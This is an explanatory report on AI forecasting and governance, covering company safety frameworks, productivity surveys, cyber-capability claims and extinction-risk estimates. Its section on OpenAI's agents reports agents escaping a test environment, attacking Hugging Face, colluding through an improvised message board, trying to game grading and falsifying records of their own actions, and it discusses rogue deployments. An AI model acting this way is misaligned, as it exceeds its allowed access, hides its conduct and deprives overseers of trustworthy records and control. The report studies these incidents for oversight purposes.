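Each company has written rules for these decisions. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| How it works | High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too | Anthropic publishes risk reports and a safety roadmap, with rules for outside review | Critical capability levels mark where severe risks could arise |
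| Notable change | Removed persuasion as a category | Dropped its promise to pause on its own | Added "tracked" capability levels in some fields |

OpenAI used to rate how well its models could change people's beliefs. In April 2025 it decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating misuse. Persuasion fits the new criteria badly because opinions change gradually and for many reasons. But the change meant that nobody could score the forecasts about persuasion in AI Digest's survey.

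Anthropic's change was larger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. An executive was blunter, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

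The argument about competitors may be correct, but it concerns how Anthropic should respond to a danger and gives no reason to think the models had become safer. By June Anthropic was finding it harder than before to rule out that its models had crossed one of its biological thresholds. The change also made the company harder to hold to account. If Anthropic had continued without adequate protections under the old policy, anyone could have called it a breach. It is difficult to show that a company has broken a promise to respond flexibly.

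Google DeepMind has made smaller changes to its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of its critical levels to focus on the most serious threats, and said it applied protections before models reached those levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security standards but found the new governance section thin. It also criticized the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

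That objection also applies to the other two companies, although the law has begun to limit their freedom. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

### How much AI speeds up its makers

A company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research could improve its models faster than anyone expects, so Anthropic asks its employees how much its models help them. For Opus 4.6, 16 people answered. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%, or about 2.5 times their normal output, according to a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With so few answers, one high estimate can raise the average a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%. In April 2026, the typical answer for Mythos Preview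 was four times normal output.

It is unclear what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that one plain reading is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI help if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. Redwood's writer said he would expect powerful AI much sooner if that were true. Employees may instead have been thinking only of the tasks where they use AI most. If an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes that half four times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the time, an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times.

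Anthropic was cautious about what the survey meant for research. It wrote in the Mythos system card that some early reports of large gains from the model had not held up, and that Mythos did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

Experiments give lower figures. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, since they thought it was 1.25 times their speed without AI and it was actually 0.84 times.

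METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, which makes them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. More programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI may help those programmers most. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. It also could not accurately time people who had several AI agents working at once.

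METR (2026) also ran a survey, in which respondents thought AI had roughly doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They may use AI differently, but they also knew especially well how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

These results don't refute the fourfold figure, because the trials used tools older than Mythos and took place outside Anthropic. Dividing it by 1.5, the factor by which people overestimated in 2025, would give about 2.7, but nobody knows whether people still overestimate by as much. The surveys are better evidence of change, because the rise from one to the next reflects a real improvement unless Anthropic's employees became much more prone to exaggerate in a few months. METR's October assessment of the company, described earlier, also found a substantial speed-up, although its estimates varied widely.

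### The claims for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's claim that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to secure their software with the model. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on several tests, and its release had caused no disaster.

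Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and considered the two skills separately. It combined about 15 benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

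One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, but others came from outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, so Anthropic's claim about exploitation has good independent support.

The claim about finding flaws is harder to assess, because no suitable public benchmark still had room for higher scores. Records from 21 large organisations show that the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also spending far more on the search, and a company that runs ten times as many searches will find more flaws even with an old model.

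The test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools when Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this suggests that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws, but curl may also have had few flaws left for any tool to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had not found any new type of flaw.

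Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This could still save defenders a lot of work. So Anthropic was right about exploitation but may have overstated how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws. Anthropic's commercial interest is ambiguous here, since a frightening announcement advertises the model but withholding the model gives up sales.

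### What OpenAI expected of its agents

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card while this was happening.

In the card, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor. This included serious misbehaviour that users would strongly object to, such as turning off monitoring or getting around security controls. OpenAI stressed that the rates remained low and that it had never seen Sol misbehave as part of a wider plan. It also judged that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on its own.

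The break-in doesn't show that these statements were false. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a different model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, although Sol agents took part. The agents were also running with weaker safeguards than the public products. But that means the card gave readers little information about the most dangerous thing OpenAI was doing at the time.

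A low rate of misbehaviour is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands for this test. If one agent in 10,000 would try to set up a forbidden way of communicating, the chance that at least one in a group of 20,000 tries is 1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup>, or 86%. The other agents can then use whatever it has built.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, some after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They were mostly trying to learn how the test would be marked so that they could cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports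 that its marking system didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort gained them nothing.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The people leading that response did not know the board was significant, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

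OpenAI's access to private information did not help it much, because the people who had the information did not make the decision. The company also looked for the wrong things. After the incident, it used what it had learned to improve its monitoring tools, then searched the records again and found that complex cheating and forbidden communication had both been increasing during a training run that contributed to the internal model. In some cases the training had rewarded the cheating.

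An outside assessment had come closer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected them to become harder to shut down within months. METR had identified the kind of danger that followed, but the match is only partial because it gave no probabilities and the July agents were part of an authorised test.

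The investigation of the break-in was limited. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI to analyse most of the records. They studied mainly the week of 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful attempts. This is worrying because companies rely on such records to judge how their models behave.

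OpenAI became more cautious after the break-in. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, its next major model. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release. The company had a reason to wait under its own framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and it was also reviewing its safety practices. However, researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that stronger controls alone will not stop more capable agents from escaping.

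### Forecasts by company leaders

The people who run AI companies also make public forecasts. These are some of the best known.

| Forecast | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the smartest person, probably by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk of xAI, April 2024 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | Too early for most companies |
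| AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Arguably met in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years | Amodei, May 2025 | No sign so far, open until 2030 |
| AI will probably produce new insights in 2026 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025 | Right |

Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That may be true, but he had not limited the forecast to those companies, and most programmers elsewhere were still writing much of their own code. He had apparently generalized from his own company to all the others.

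Altman's forecast in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* clearly came true when OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. His October 2025 goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 was less precise, and nobody can score it without knowing what an intern must be able to do. In July, OpenAI still rated its public models below High in self-improvement.

The leaders were more accurate about what AI would be able to do than about how quickly it would spread or change the economy. They have an obvious reason to predict fast progress, because such predictions attract investors and staff. But the superforecasters and academic researchers, who had no such interest, made larger errors on mathematics by predicting progress that was too slow. None of the leaders attached a numerical probability to these forecasts, so their Brier scores can't be calculated. People also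 remember bold predictions best, so a list of famous ones is weak evidence of how often executives are right.

### Private access and commercial interest

Outside assessors could correct for a company's interests if they had the same access as the company, but they currently need its permission for that. METR let each company withdraw from its spring assessment without anyone being told. It also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly prove and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment for that work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

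Access has nonetheless improved. The companies in the spring assessment had no right to approve METR's public report, which some earlier agreements had allowed. After the break-in, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more records when they pointed out gaps. But Wijk and colleagues, who stand by their conclusions, acknowledge that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

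A company's admissions are easier to believe than its reassurances, because bad news can drive customers away. OpenAI published the warnings it had missed and the evidence that its training had rewarded cheating. But by then Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have published without that pressure.

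## Estimates of human extinction from AI

Researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, with medians ranging from about 0.1% to 25%. Testing an AI company's models can reveal dangerous abilities, but it cannot give this probability, and the usual ways of choosing between rival forecasts hardly work here.

### The estimates and their questions

| Group | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
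|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming HLMI will exist | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from advances in AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | None | 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
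| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI safety and existential risk specialists | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Grace and colleagues report the researchers' figures from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and list the medians from the 2022 tournament. The last row comes from 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields.

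The 5% in the first row is probably the most quoted of these numbers. The researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect, from extremely good to extremely bad. A respondent could count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad even if nobody died. The question had no deadline, so the answers cover the year 3000 as well as 2100. The tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, so its figures should be lower even if its participants had agreed with the researchers about everything.

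The specialists' 25% estimate is the hardest to compare with the rest because the question didn't mention AI. Some respondents were thinking of nuclear war. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and others disagreed about whether people who hand power to AI that shares their values count as disempowered.

The researchers' median estimate of the chance that losing control of AI would end humanity was twice their median for advances in AI ending humanity in any way, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, and the groups differed less than the medians suggest. In the group asked about any advances in AI, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the group asked about losing control, a difference that could be due to chance. So many people answer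 5% or 10% that a few extra answers on one side can double the median.

The average estimate is higher than the median. The average probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though respondents in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years sooner than those in 2022 had. Researchers might reasonably expect powerful AI sooner and also think it safer, but the survey doesn't show whether they had a reason to.

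### Who answers

People who think AI is harmless rarely take jobs trying to prevent an AI disaster, so surveys of safety specialists will produce high estimates whether or not the danger is real. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes an earlier survey whose author sent it directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

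The same problem affects broader surveys to a lesser degree. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Studying the subject may have convinced them, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

People within each group also disagree widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The second figure is 48 times the first, while the AI experts' median is only eight times the superforecasters' median. There were few AI experts, and the 95% interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

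### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed college graduates with no special knowledge. When it asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X" and showed them the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues cite this result as an extreme case of a framing effect.

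The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the effect, though both probably did. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is already a large risk of extinction. The lightning example may have pushed answers too low by making one in a million seem like a normal size for a risk. Neither answer is a good estimate of what the public believes, since most of these people probably had no number in mind.

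Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that most of the experts had already formed careful views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but repeating the experiment on both groups would test it.

### What a track record can show

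If accurate forecasters mostly gave low estimates of extinction, or mostly high ones, that would be a reason to prefer their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in 2025, using the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

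In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was not correlated with estimates of extinction risk from AI. This undermines two popular arguments. Some people trust the superforecasters' 0.38% because superforecasters have the best record, and others trust the experts' 3% because the experts underestimated AI progress less.

It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that better forecasters really do tend to give lower estimates of extinction, with a correlation of 0.25 between true skill and low estimates, and that only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill while the rest is luck. The correlation the institute would observe is then

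0.25 × √0.3 = 0.14

With 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 could easily be due to chance, so the institute would have found nothing significant. A true correlation of 0.6 would have shrunk only to 0.33, which the institute would probably have detected. On these invented figures, the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Even a strong link would not show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eighty.

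A longer record of ordinary questions wouldn't help much in judging estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and there the difference barely affects their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

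The number is so large partly because most of the questions in the example aren't about rare events. Testers could detect the second forecaster's error much sooner by asking only about rare events. If he gives 1% to each of 500 independent events and none of them happens, his figures are almost certainly too high, because the chance of that if they were right would be 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.7%. Such a test is practical for floods or plane crashes, and would show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, though one who does could still be right about AI.

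### Months of argument

The tournament's four months of debate left the two sides about as far apart as before. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

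The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate, but many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

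The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. METR's spring 2026 assessment found small rogue deployments plausible, which partly satisfies this crux.

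Events before 2030 matter little to the dispute because the two sides expect similar technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. They differed on what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

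The two groups' estimates are much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore think AI is dangerous but that most of the danger lies centuries away, so quoting their 0.12% as evidence that the worry is silly misreads them.

A 2025 pilot study by METR and the institute narrowed down where the two sides disagree. Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they gave 20.5% and 18%, so evidence of that ability would settle most of this dispute. They disagreed far more about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The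 experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and the gap remained even when they were asked to assume that progress had become ten times as fast. The study had only 18 participants, but its results, like those of the adversarial collaboration, suggest that the two sides mainly disagree about the steps between a powerful AI and a disaster.

This stubbornness isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

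### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They argue that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a number alone is not enough. In their view, forecasters could support such a number with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, but have none of these.

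Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation without having seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor an equivalent theory of how AI companies and governments will behave, so they rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor found the tournament's written explanations full of ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

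Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because many people go into AI research believing it will change the world, and because a high estimate can be a way of showing commitment in AI safety circles. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are also reasons why estimates might be too low, but they leave those aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

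If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because they think experts usually forecast worse. The tournament's later results don't support this, since the two groups tied.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Both statements depend on how large the risk is and what would change it. Hickman worked for Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she had a professional interest in the value of forecasts, but her point is still valid. A reader of the original essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want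 policies that work if the risk is high.

Hickman's main example accidentally shows one benefit of numbers, which is that people can check them for consistency. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

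Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the evidence behind the estimates is poor. But to conclude from this that governments should refuse to restrict AI, one also needs a view about how large the risk is or who bears the burden of proof.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reporting how much is unknown along with the estimate. Lohn imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Based on the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility.

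An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could mean that 25% of the evidence points towards it and 75% against, or that 0.1% points towards it, 0.3% points against, and the remaining 99.6% is unknown. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but in the second, Plausibility, which includes the unknown share, is 99.7%. Lohn wants officials to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show officials how little anyone knows, but not what to do about it.

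### A cheap precaution and a costly one

An official doesn't need an exact probability to make a decision. It is enough to know whether the risk is above or below the level at which a precaution becomes worth its cost. If p is the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk which the precaution removes, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the precaution, then the precaution is worth it when

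p × r × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Outside testing of the strongest AI models would cost $20 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. A long pause in training larger models would cost $500 billion and remove half.

| | Testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.4% | $40 billion | $200 billion |
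| Expected benefit if the risk is 3% | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Lowest risk at which it is worth the cost | 0.2% | 1% |

Testing is justified at about the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and also at the AI experts' estimate, so both groups could support it without resolving their disagreement. The pause is justified only at the experts' estimate. Even if it never states a probability, a government that rejects testing is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%, unless it thinks that testing works less well or that a catastrophe would do less damage than assumed here.

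The other inputs matter as much as the probability. If the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, the pause becomes worthwhile at 0.1%, and both precautions are worth their cost at both estimates. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent value the loss far higher, and at that value almost any risk justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

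A risk researcher commenting on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the probability of doom matters only for specific decisions, so analysts should first work out what level of risk would change each one. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, tried something like this in 2026. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The 111 respondents were national security practitioners and policymakers, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, also from IST. Their answers are more useful for policy than another median estimate of the risk, but they mix beliefs about danger with tolerance for it. Someone who sees a 1%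 risk and accepts none would give the same answer as someone who sees 30% and accepts 20%.

### Robust plans and triggers

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, doesn't require agreement on the probabilities. Analysts calculate how each policy would turn out in many possible futures, varying the size of the risk, the policy's cost and how well it works. They note where each policy does badly, then look for one that does acceptably in most of those futures or that officials could change in time.

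In the example, testing is worth the money at both estimates, unless the risk is 0.4% and testing removes less than 5% of it. A government should therefore find out how well testing works before arguing further about extinction. The pause is more of a gamble. Ordering it loses a net $300 billion if the risk is 0.4%, and not ordering it gives up $1 trillion if the risk is 3%. The government could begin testing now and prepare for a pause without ordering one, for instance by working out how to detect secret training runs.

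In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI without first agreeing on its probability, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans, including some in which AGI arrives within a few years. They put particular weight on being able to change course, because the new plans will be partly wrong.

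It also advises governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Its suggested triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's longest measured time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, or between three and four working days, so by that measure the first hasn't happened. The second is harder to check from outside because the companies hold the evidence. A trigger is useful only if the government also specifies who measures it and what success rate counts.

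The review would base safety measures on what AI can do and whether this changes an existing danger, but would let help for workers wait until AI visibly affects jobs. There is still time to respond once job losses appear in statistics, but there might be no second chance after an extinction-level disaster.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and want universities, governments and civil society to check influential models separately. Such independence is hard to find on this subject. Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, funded both AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the adversarial collaboration. The two projects are therefore less separate than they look, though the shared funding is not evidence that anyone altered a result. RAND's review has a smaller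 problem with independence. RAND discloses that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which its researchers directed, checked and revised.

Forecasts about AI can also affect the outcome, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what astronomers publish unless someone deflects it. Investors who believe AGI is close may pay for the computers that bring it closer. Governments may act on a warning of extinction, and if the danger then passes, people may say the forecaster was wrong.

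Conditional forecasts partly solve this. A forecaster who puts the risk at 3% if governments do nothing and 1% if they require testing shows officials how much their choice matters, which a single figure of 2% would not. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of this kind. But only one of the two conditions will occur, and a single outcome won't show whether the risk was 1% or 3%.
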